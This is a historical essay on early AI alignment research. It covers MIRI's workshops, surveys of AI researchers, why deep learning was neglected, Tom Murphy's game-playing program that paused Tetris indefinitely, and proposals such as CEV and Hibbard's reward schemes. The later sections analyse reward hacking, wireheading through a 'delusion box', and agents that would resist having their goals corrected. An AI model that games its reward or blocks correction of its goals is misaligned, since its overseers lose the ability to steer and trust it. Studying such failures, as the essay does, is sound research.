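MIRI (2016) reported that Patrick LaVictoire had joined the research team in 2015 and that Demski and Mihály Bárász had agreed to join as research fellows. LaVictoire's approach to cooperation between programs was one of the successes of April 2013, and Bárász had been at the first workshop. For these three, two to four years passed between the workshop and a full-time post, so a review written in early 2014 could not have counted them.

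Muehlhauser was less satisfied with how the workshops spread the research. They introduced many new people to the problems but led to less independent work than he had hoped. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, the median rating was 8.5 out of 10, but enjoying a week-long workshop in Berkeley is weak evidence that someone will keep working on the subject at home.

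He thought MIRI had published about as much on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all previous years combined, though he called this impression subjective. MIRI had published little before then because it had mostly done outreach from 2006 until early 2013. He also believed that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress from 2000 to 2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Outsiders had no good way to check that claim.

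### Effects on the research

A one-week meeting suits problems that a small group can state and make progress on within days. MIRI designed the April workshop partly to find out quickly which problems were most tractable, and in September the participants spent some of the time thinking up "well-posed problems". A week was enough to find the central idea of the November 2012 result, but Christiano was still developing it eleven months later. MIRI might have chosen the same problems even with a full-time team, because it also had other reasons to prefer precise mathematical questions.

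Muehlhauser saw that part-time researchers could fit some of this work into their existing careers, because many of the open problems could be presented as ordinary questions in logic, economics or computer science, with no mention of Friendly AI. But he had found that people who approached a problem with the aim of publishing in a journal often ended up working on a closely related problem that was of no use for Friendly AI. In his view, the people who had contributed most were thinking explicitly about Friendly AI.

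Many results also went unwritten for years. Yudkowsky worked out his timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every copy of its own reasoning, in about 2005, but he didn't describe it in much detail until 2009 and 2010. Many of the problems that MIRI presented in 2013 came from work he did between 2003 and 2009, some of it with Marcello Herreshoff.

The delay made the work hard to review. In the discussion of Salamon's 2009 call, Yudkowsky wrote that preparing his mathematics for publication was a lower priority than his book on rationality. Wei Dai replied that he understood the decision theory intuitively but could not look for flaws in it because the description was not detailed enough. Few people outside the institute knew the subject as well as Dai, so hardly anyone else could have checked the theory either.

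The book was going slowly too. Sotala, a visiting fellow in 2010, wrote that Yudkowsky had asked the fellows for help because he was writing very little without constant feedback. With Sotala there, Yudkowsky broke his record for words written in a day.

By 2013 MIRI was trying to have other people do Yudkowsky's writing for him. A paper on self-modifying agents had taken about two months of researchers' time, so for the next problem Yudkowsky posted rough notes to a Facebook group, and Bensinger and several others turned them into posts for LessWrong. MIRI and FHI also had a large backlog of finished strategic research that nobody had written up clearly, which frustrated some of their readers.

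Yudkowsky worked for the institute full-time, so part-time work can't fully explain these delays. His priorities and the lack of anyone else who could write up the ideas contributed at least as much.

Two people wrote most of MIRI's strategic analysis in 2013. Of the 23 analysis posts it listed for that year, Muehlhauser wrote fifteen and Yudkowsky six. MIRI estimated that a typical short post took between 5 and 25 person-hours and a typical in-depth one between 10 and 60. At those rates, the fourteen short posts and nine in-depth ones took between 160 and 890 hours, or 4 to 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. Muehlhauser wrote his share while also running the institute.

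Few outsiders were in a position to review any of this. The most common complaints Muehlhauser heard from the kind of senior researchers MIRI wanted to work with were that its work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. People who already knew each other well therefore did much of the reviewing. MIRI spent more than 100 hours in 2013 commenting on drafts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Muehlhauser and Shulman each had a paper with Bostrom that year. Reviewers this close to an author can find mistakes in an argument, but they are less likely to question an assumption they share with the author.

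### The freedom of unpaid researchers

Unpaid researchers had the advantage of not needing anyone's approval for their topics. Dai, whom Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, wrote in 2009 that he could work on whatever interested him without outside funding. He could therefore ignore academic status, but he argued that the institute could not, because most potential donors were not experts and had little else to judge it by.

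Dai's interest in decision theory was mainly philosophical. He wanted to know how probabilities should work for someone who might have several copies, and for years he had found few people to discuss the question with. His work led to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it saw any evidence.

Ten years later, in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), Dai wrote that his best ideas had come from taking part in mailing lists and forums. One was updateless decision theory, which combined partial ideas that others had been discussing. He mostly commented on other people's posts, which felt more like play than work, and he was embarrassed to admit this when people asked what he did as an independent researcher. He recommended the method but said he might be an extreme case in finding it so easy.

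Decision theory was the area where people outside the institute contributed most. In March 2010 the institute held a workshop on it with Yudkowsky, Dai, Armstrong, Drescher and Salamon, and about a dozen others came for some of the discussions. Afterwards the group set up a mailing list. Muehlhauser credited the list with much of the later progress, and said most of that progress came from people who did not work for MIRI, such as Dai, Slepnev, Armstrong and Vladimir Nesov.

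Dai is also a partial exception to Muehlhauser's rule that the best contributors have Friendly AI in mind. He started from a puzzle about probability, though he knew the Friendly AI arguments well and agreed that nobody could prove an AI safe without a well-defined decision theory for it.

### Hours and influence

Even if all these people had recorded their hours, the totals would be hard to interpret. MIRI reported in 2016 that its full-time staff worked 40 to 50 hours a week on average, and that some worked 60 to 100 in busy periods. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, put little weight on these figures, particularly for researchers, who often had ideas away from their desks. Scott Garrabrant was walking to work when he came up with MIRI's best-known result of that year, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Working time would be even harder to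 separate from free time for someone like Dai, who had no research post.

Staff lists also omit people whose influence was informal. Nick Beckstead wrote a philosophy dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future, partly because of conversations with people at FHI, but no FHI staff list would show that. People developed updateless decision theory largely on LessWrong, which MIRI ran, and on the mailing list that came out of MIRI's 2010 workshop, but MIRI's own publications omit most of that work.

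## Surveys, experiments and recollections: deep learning before 2015

Before 2015, MIRI, FHI and their associates produced mathematics, philosophy and forecasts, but ran hardly any experiments. This can look like a mistake now, because the most capable AI systems of the following decade were deep neural networks. Surveys from the period help us judge whether it looked like a mistake at the time, because respondents did not know which technique would be most successful.

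### What AI researchers expected

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They made up the term because familiar ones, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "singularity", would have linked the survey to a particular camp.

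| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Bad or extremely bad outcome | Existential catastrophe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
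| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The last two columns give the average probability that respondents assigned to each outcome, assuming someone builds such a machine. Across all groups, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of one by 2022 and a 90% chance by 2075. These medians leave out anyone who ticked "never", including the 28 people who did so when asked for the 90% date.

The totals give more weight to people already interested in the subject. The first two groups, who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, supplied 115 of the 170 replies. The most cited authors were closer to mainstream AI research. On average they put the chance of existential catastrophe at 8%, a third of the figure from the AGI conferences but still high for such an event. A few very worried respondents could have raised that average, however, and 71 of the 100 authors did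 not reply.

Some people refused to take part because they rejected the premise. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether others had not responded for similar reasons, they wrote personally to 28 of them, but only three answered. The two from the most cited group expected such a machine earlier than their colleagues did, but three replies are too few to rule out a bias.

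Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and let respondents choose as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share | Approach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Another method known to at least one investigator | 23.7% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
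| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | Robotics | 4.1% |
| A completely unknown method | 32.5% | Bayesian nets | 2.6% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | | |

No approach won a majority. The shares add up to about 473%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five options. Respondents chose neural networks almost twice as often as logic-based systems, but a third expected a contribution from a method nobody had yet discovered. The groups gave similar answers, except on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software. 46% of the AGI group chose it, but none of the most cited authors did. People who favoured a particular approach did not give noticeably earlier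 or later dates than the rest.

Müller and Bostrom's list had no separate entry for deep learning. Deep learning's later success came from combining neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, and at most 35.5% of respondents ticked all three. Müller and Bostrom put little weight on the options, which they had collected from many sources, partly to get respondents thinking before they named a year.

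Even so, someone choosing a technique in 2012 would have found no clear favourite in the answers. The alignment field's 2014 budget could have paid for at most 22 researchers. If they had been divided in proportion to these answers, fewer than two would have worked on neural networks. That is a fair defence of MIRI's search for theory that would apply to any design, but a weaker defence of having nobody work on neural networks.

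AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, won an image-recognition contest in the autumn of 2012, weeks before the first group received the questionnaire. The most cited authors received theirs in May 2013, and they were not significantly keener on neural networks than the other respondents. They may have heard about the result without changing their view of the route to human-level AI.

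In 1973 Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom cite. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial.

### The AAAI panel and the LessWrong interviews

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel to consider AI's long-term effects. Its members discussed these effects by email and phone for several months and then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

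In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, their interim report as the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the panel's overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

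The panel's members nevertheless agreed that more safety research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, because it could reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely, so that they could study how likely it was. MIRI could have agreed with both recommendations, even though it disagreed with the panel about the danger.

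The committee was hand-picked, so it can't represent the whole field. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, who soon became prominent in deep learning. The list does not include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun or Yoshua Bengio, who led the revival of neural networks, or anyone from the Singularity Institute or FHI. Horvitz and Selman gave no vote counts, so their summary could leave out a good deal of disagreement.

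About five years later, Selman recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had felt "no high urgency" to act. The warnings had come from outside AI, and members had found them too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. If he was right, practical results from neural networks did more to change opinion than the alignment community's decade of arguments.

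Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who wrote as XiXiDu, emailed individual researchers to ask when human-level AI would arrive, how fast it might improve itself and whether it could cause human extinction. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the published interviews to 2011–2013.

Three AI researchers answered on the record in the first instalment. Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2052 and put the chance of extinction from badly designed AI below 1%. Tim Finin of the University of Maryland gave even odds of human-level AI within 100 years and put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. Pat Hayes would not give a date because he thought it made no sense to measure intelligence on a single scale, and he put the risk of extinction at zero.

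Hayes said that a machine would have no ambitions unless someone built them in. He imagined a superintelligent question-answering system as an unworldly scholar who thinks about whatever people ask and otherwise wants to be left alone. LessWrong readers replied that even a machine that cared only about answering a hard question could have a reason to take over more computers to think with. Another reader doubted this and thought someone might build a very capable question-answerer with no tendency to change itself or the world. They disagreed about what follows from giving a machine a goal, and a forecast of computing power would not have settled that.

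One anonymous researcher questioned whether an AI would rapidly improve itself. Many people with human-level intelligence had worked on AI for a long time without producing a human-level machine, so he saw no reason why a human-level AI would do much better at improving itself. The analogy is weaker if the AI could run faster than a person or make many copies of itself, but it shows that some researchers had a specific reason for their doubts.

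The interviews are more useful for arguments like these than for numbers. Kruel said he was writing to many hundreds of researchers, but he published answers from only about three dozen people, including a mathematician and a historian. In the first instalment, eleven others declined to answer or did not want their answers published, and several said the subject was outside their expertise. The questions also changed between rounds. When he asked how much money should go towards reducing the risk, three of the five answers he offered were for more money, and readers complained that the question was loaded.

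### Inside the deep-learning laboratories

David Krueger, later an AI safety researcher, was among the first people to go into deep learning because they feared human extinction. In recollections published in 2026, he describes hearing a short talk in 2009 in which a professor concluded that neural networks did not work. In late 2012 he took Hinton's free online course and saw that they worked. He remembers deep learning then as a fringe subject with only a handful of research groups.

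Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He expected to find that the experts there either had good reasons for not worrying about extinction, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. Most of them turned out not to have really thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would eat the earth, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

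He recalls that Bengio, who later became a leading advocate of work on these risks, at first blamed the public concern on people reading too much science fiction. The group discussed the subject seriously only after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. An email discussion about the book's press coverage and FLI's open letter drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

Krueger wrote this more than ten years later, when he was campaigning on the issue and already knew that deep learning had succeeded. He admits he does not remember the conversation over drinks well. He used to believe he was the first person to enter AI because of extinction risk, but later learned that Owain Evans had done so a couple of years earlier. He also corrected his account of when Stuart Russell began speaking out, which was in 2013, before Bostrom's book. Both mistakes are about who did something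 first, which people often misremember.

Other parts of Krueger's account are more reliable. He reproduces the email he sent when he joined the discussion, so the evidence for his views at the time does not depend on his memory. His description of colleagues who had never considered the question also fits the replies Kruel received from researchers who felt unqualified to answer, though it is still one student's impression of one laboratory. His view that the evidence for deep learning was already there in 2012 needs more caution, because about 60% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did not tick neural networks.

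Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind and had better access than any student. In a 2011 interview with Kruel, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and ranked AI as the century's top risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

Legg also expected machines to learn most of what they could do. At the end of 2011 he predicted that within eight years a system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. He told Kruel that human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind soon began work on the game-playing part.

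When Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build it, Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He thought researchers could usefully study some theoretical questions, but an abstract analysis of a human-level AI's safety would be "very shaky" because nobody agreed on how such an AI would work. One reader objected that researchers could understand a range of designs and check that they were safe before building any.

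DeepMind took one step on safety in 2014, when it made Google promise to set up an ethics board as a condition of buying the company, according to *What is superintelligence?* (2016), a blog's introduction to the subject. But DeepMind published no safety experiments before 2015, although Legg had the computers and colleagues to run them.

### Hardware, skill and belief

The alignment community ran no deep-learning experiments, perhaps because it lacked the hardware, because it lacked people able to do or supervise the work, or because its members did not believe that neural networks mattered.

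AlexNet is a good test of the hardware explanation because it was the most important deep-learning result of the period. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It had about 60 million adjustable weights, and training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that sold for roughly $500 each. In the contest, the right label was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

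Even MIRI's small spending on information technology in 2014 would have covered several machines of this kind. Researchers usually have many failed runs before one succeeds, so AlexNet cost more than a single training run. But an outside group would not have needed to break a record, and the Toronto researchers had made their code for graphics cards public. MIRI owned little computing equipment because it chose to spend its money on other things.

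AlexNet only labelled pictures, so it was of limited use for studying a machine that pursues the wrong goal. A system that chose its own actions was more relevant, and DeepMind published one in December 2013. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained neural networks to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Each network estimated Q(s, a), the total future score to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later points counting for less. After each move, training pushed the estimate closer to

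r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The maximum is over the possible next actions *a′*. The researchers used the same network design and settings for all seven games. Their method beat earlier methods on six games and an expert human player on three.

The hardware demands were again modest. The learning curves in the paper cover 100 rounds of training at about half an hour each, or roughly two days. Other researchers had already released a free program for running Atari games in AI experiments, but DeepMind did not release its code until 2015, so an outside group would first have had to rebuild the system from the paper. The Atari results came out thirteen months before the Puerto Rico conference, which left little time for safety experiments on such agents.

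Deep-learning researchers found one important failure in the meantime. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues, including Sutskever, showed that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. They did not present this as work on AI alignment, and the alignment community was not involved, but it shows that people who knew how to train networks could run safety-relevant experiments in 2013.

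Skill was a more serious obstacle than hardware. Training a deep network took practical experience that was hard to get outside a few laboratories. Most of the participants with doctorates at MIRI's 2013 workshops were mathematicians. Even Krueger spent his early months in Montreal learning basic programming. Anyone in his position who wanted to work on extinction risk would also have struggled to find a supervisor who took it seriously.

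But people could learn deep learning if they wanted to. Hinton's lectures were free, and Krueger had a place at one of the best laboratories within about a year of watching them. Nate Soares had retrained just as quickly for MIRI, but in mathematics. The shortage of deep-learning skill therefore resulted partly from what the community thought was worth learning.

Yudkowsky's blog posts are the best evidence of those beliefs. The most relevant one dates from 17 November 2008 (MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*). In it, he complained that people treated logic and neural networks (the older term is "connectionist" AI) as the only two options, so that every failure of logic-based AI seemed to count in favour of neural networks. He saw them as two designs among a great many. He also wrote that neural networks had failed to produce real AI for 30 years, though he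 added that this proved nothing by itself.

He understood the technique and respected parts of it. The post explains backpropagation, the method by which a network learns from its errors. It works out how much each weight *w* contributed to the error *E* and changes the weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

w → w − η ∂E/∂w

The number η sets the size of the step. Yudkowsky wrote that this worked well on many real problems. He even thought a neural network was easier to analyse than a typical logic program, because more of the thinking took place inside the computer, where he could look at it. But he told a reader he was "no fan of neurons", and in an earlier post he had mocked people outside the field who thought neural networks were a revolutionary new idea.

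Some readers now treat the posts as proof that he dismissed neural networks, while others remember him as open to most methods. He did not recommend studying neural networks, but he had even less hope for old-fashioned logic-based AI, which he thought would fail even on a computer the size of the moon.

Someone who thought neural networks very promising could still have accepted his case for starting on theory early. By his count, researchers had taken 17 years to get from the first simple neural network in 1957 to backpropagation, which he thought was obvious in retrospect. He thought theory for Friendly AI could easily take as long or longer, so he saw no reason to wait even if AI might be 30 years away. One reader replied that AI now had many more researchers, with better computers and communication, and would solve a similar problem faster.

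Of the three explanations, belief fits MIRI best and hardware fits it worst. None of them fits Legg, who had computers and skilled colleagues and expected learning systems to succeed. His interview suggests another reason, that nobody yet had a system close enough to human-level AI for its safety to be worth testing. DeepMind was also a young company with much else to do.

### A program that paused Tetris

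Some useful experiments did not need deep learning. On 1 April 2013 Tom Murphy, a programmer with a doctorate in computer science, published a program that played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System. Although the program was real, he presented it at SIGBOVIK, an annual conference of joke papers at Carnegie Mellon University.

Murphy's program worked out a goal from a recording of a person playing. He did not tell it the rules or the aim of any game. The console's working memory holds 2,048 bytes, each storing a number, and some of these numbers go up as a player does well. In *Super Mario Bros.*, they include the level number and Mario's position along the level. The program searched the recording for ordered lists of bytes that tended to rise together. To compare two moments in a game, it found the first byte in a list that differed between them and ranked the moment with the higher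 number above the other, much as a dictionary orders words.

The program then played by trial and error. It ran the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore the state of a game at any moment. It tried out various sequences of button presses, compared the results by its lists and kept the sequence that did best. This worked well on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

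In *Tetris*, where the player has to fit falling blocks into complete rows, the program stacked the blocks badly and soon filled the screen. Just before it lost, it pressed the pause button and left the game paused for good. Any other choice led to the end of the game, where the numbers it was trying to raise would fall. If U is the value the program gave to a state of the game, then

U(game over) < U(paused) ≈ U(now)

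so pausing was the best move it could find.

Murphy wanted a program that played well, but he gave it the goal of keeping certain numbers high. For the person in the recording, playing well also raised the numbers, but the program found a situation where it could keep them high without playing well. Its success at *Super Mario Bros.* had not revealed this problem, so good behaviour in one game was poor evidence that the goal was right. A machine meant to learn human values by watching people may go wrong in the same way, by learning something that merely accompanies what they care about.

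The experiment is much weaker evidence about advanced AI. Murphy's program looked only a short way ahead, using a perfect copy of the game that it could rewind at any time. No machine will have a copy of the world like that. The program also had no model of people or of the possibility that someone might switch it off. Murphy could have solved the problem by removing the pause button, whereas MIRI was worried about machines that would understand such a correction and try to prevent it. A single funny example also can't show how often badly chosen goals cause trouble, because people remember the games where something odd happened.

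Even with these limits, the program counts against all three explanations, because Murphy did not need an expensive computer, a deep-learning supervisor or any faith in neural networks. Many LessWrong readers could program well enough to try something similar, but they probably saw no need. They already assumed that a machine would pursue its goal literally, so a demonstration would have taught them little. It might have been more useful to researchers like Hayes, who did not share that assumption.

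## Published proposals: the rival methods

Murphy's program learned the wrong goal from a recording of good play. By 2013 researchers had published dozens of ideas for preventing that kind of mistake in far more capable machines. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected them in a survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which MIRI released that year and a journal published at the end of 2014.

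The published proposals can be sorted into three groups. The first contains measures for society to take, such as regulating AI research, abandoning it, or enhancing people so they can keep pace with machines. The second would restrain a machine from outside, for example by keeping it off the internet. The third would make the machine safe through its internal design. This group includes fixed moral laws, machines that only answer questions (similar to Karnofsky's "tool AI"), and machines that learn human values.

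Sotala and Yampolskiy commented briefly on the proposals and picked out the ones they found most promising, but they had little besides argument to base their judgments on. Most of the proposals were essays or sets of equations that nobody had turned into a program, and critics usually attacked them with thought experiments. The proposals would also have been hard to compare fairly because they were for different kinds of AI. Some needed a machine that could model the whole of humanity, while others could start with a household robot.

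### Yudkowsky's two plans

*Creating Friendly AI* began as a short supplement to a paper on how to build an AI. When the first version went out for comment in April 2001, it was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper, according to Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine being stupid or misinformed, because he expected it to improve far beyond the human level. He also assumed, as a precaution, that nobody could restrain it by force. Its designers would therefore have to give it goals that it would keep voluntarily, and a way to notice if they had chosen those goals badly.

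Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat its goals as estimates of something outside itself. It would treat what a programmer told it about friendliness as evidence, which later statements could overturn, and it would examine how its makers had reached their views in case they had made a mistake. As an example, he imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller should find out which side is safer, whichever faction its programmers belong to.

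The Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* discusses how to design a goal system for a seed AI but leaves open what the goals should be. Progress would have meant a system that stayed open to correction however often the AI rewrote itself. The document describes mechanisms at length but includes no working program.

The most damaging criticism of the document came from Yudkowsky himself, who wrote in June 2006 that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps one standard piece of probability theory. The remark appears in an email by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin (Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*). Yudkowsky still stood by some of the document's criticisms of other people's methods, and added that it is far easier to see what is wrong than what is right.

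*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed what an AI's goal should be. It begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would model people and work out what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

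Yudkowsky named three things the AI would have to measure. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how far they contradict one another, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. The AI would act only where many people's wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If the results were too chaotic, the young AI would put the question aside and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

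He preferred this to a list of moral principles because he thought any list would be too short. If human values are a sum of hundreds of parts, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, a programmer who copies ten of them correctly has still told the machine to ignore all the others. The machine might keep everyone safe but take away their freedom. A list also can't correct itself, whereas CEV was only a starting procedure that would first determine what people wanted in its place.

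Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving anyone a reason to fight over the first AI. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building one and sincerely wanted to get it right. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, so he thought he should do the same.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems: the program would be enormously difficult to write, and human values may not converge. Yudkowsky answered the second by proposing that the AI do little and leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes differed. If they differed everywhere, he argued, the attempt would fail visibly and do no harm. But this only works if the machine measures disagreement correctly, and he admitted that his three measures were makeshift.

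He considered having someone look at the predicted outcome beforehand and answer only yes or no. But a good future might still horrify someone alive today. An American from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage.

He did not claim to know how to write the program. He said that ordinary programming would be hopeless and that researchers would have to teach the task to an AI that already had general intelligence. He considered choosing a good goal only moderately difficult. The hardest part, he thought, was designing a framework that would not wipe out humanity, whatever the goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restricted the idea to extremely advanced AI whose makers are very confident that they can align it. CEV would have given researchers in 2004 little to work on, because it had no small version that anyone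 could build and test.

Yudkowsky remarks in the essay that it was obsolete two days after he wrote it. He was withdrawing only part of the idea. He had confused a procedure for getting started with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and he no longer wanted the rules about how much agreement the AI needs to be fixed parts of the procedure. The LessWrong Wiki applies his remark to the whole idea. Yudkowsky also said he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

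### Training machines on human happiness

Hibbard's plan sounds much closer to ordinary machine learning. In a 2001 article, he proposed building fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. In the slides for *What is This Thing Called Love?*, he added that the machine should be like a mother who values every child, and should not simply maximise average happiness, since it could raise the average by killing unhappy people.

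Yudkowsky used the plan as an example of failure in a draft chapter for a book that Bostrom was editing. He compared it to a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise clouds. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence with the values Hibbard proposed to build in might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

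Hibbard objected on 5 June 2006 that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's, and that a superintelligence would be better than any human at telling a person from a smiley face. He also said that Yudkowsky was criticising an old idea. In 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed recognition of happiness with one that keeps learning. In the new design, one set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded by those people's agreement. Another set learns how to behave and is rewarded by the happiness that the first set detects.

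Yudkowsky replied that the machine could easily tell a human smile from a smiley face, but that this did not settle how it would classify them. Suppose the training examples are human smiles, labelled good, and dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled bad. The rule "a smiling human is good" fits every example, and so does "anything shaped like a smile is good". When the machine later meets a smiley face, the two rules give different answers, and the picture has no label to show which rule the machine's makers intended. More computing power would not supply this information. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design would not supply it either, since the machine might fill the world with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

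On 15 June, Hibbard replied that the scenario was inconsistent because it required a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to know what a human is. He argued that people mostly agree about what counts as human, and that a machine rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn to agree with them. He also listed other conditions that a fair critic should take into account. For example, the machine would score anyone who died as maximally unhappy and give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness.

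Yudkowsky was right that the examples alone don't determine the rule. Hibbard had a point too, since a very capable machine could find out what people mean by "human". But by then its reward may already be something else, and knowing what people meant would give it no reason to change. Neither could persuade the other because Hibbard saw the smiley faces as a failure of intelligence and Yudkowsky saw them as a failure of goals. A small image classifier trained on ambiguous examples could have shown how the ambiguity arises, but neither offered an experiment.

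### Hibbard's model-based agents

In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described a sharper version of the problem. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own observations, including its reward. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. With the box, the agent can count on the maximum reward of 1 if the box is real, so this option is worth at least *p*. Suppose the agent gets an average reward of *r*, less than 1, when it does honest work. Orseau and Ring showed that the honest option is then worth at most

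r × p + (1 − p)

If *r* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.9, the box is worth at least 0.9 and honest work at most 0.64. With the same *r*, the box is worth more whenever *p* is above about 0.71, and the agent can raise *p* by exploring until it finds the box. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

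Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which a journal published in 2012, offered a way out. He noticed that he cared whether his dogs were happy even when he could not see them. His concern was about the dogs in his mental picture of the world, and fooling his own eyes would only have spoiled the picture. He therefore had the agent first learn a model *q* of its environment and then compute the value of a history *h* of actions and observations from the model's hidden states *z*:

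u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The sum covers every sequence of hidden states that could have produced the history, with each sequence's value, u_q, weighted by its probability. An agent that scores well only when it knows the hidden state has a reason to keep observing accurately.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a switch that keeps its position for three steps out of four and takes a random position on the fourth. The agent scores 1 whenever it has correctly predicted the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It chooses not to use a delusion box, because the box would let it see whatever it likes but leave it guessing the switch's position, and its average would fall to 0.5.

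Hibbard acknowledged that he had only two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents, and that in a perfectly predictable world the agent could stop observing it once it had a good model. The designer also has to write the goal before the model exists. A goal such as keeping John Smith healthy works only if the agent can find John Smith and his health in the model it built. Hibbard assumed that software could do this matching.

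The smiley-face problem can recur at that point, because the software might settle on something that only resembles health. Hibbard answered that designers know enough about the physical world to write goals that will match the right things. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he accepted that errors in the learned model will produce errors in the goal, and that even a good model is an approximation.

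The 2012 article also has a proof that, under some assumptions, an agent will not choose to alter its own utility function. Hibbard found this reassuring because it meant the agent would not rewrite itself to enjoy delusions. The same proof applies to an agent with a mistaken utility function, which would not choose to correct it.

### Dewey's value learning agent

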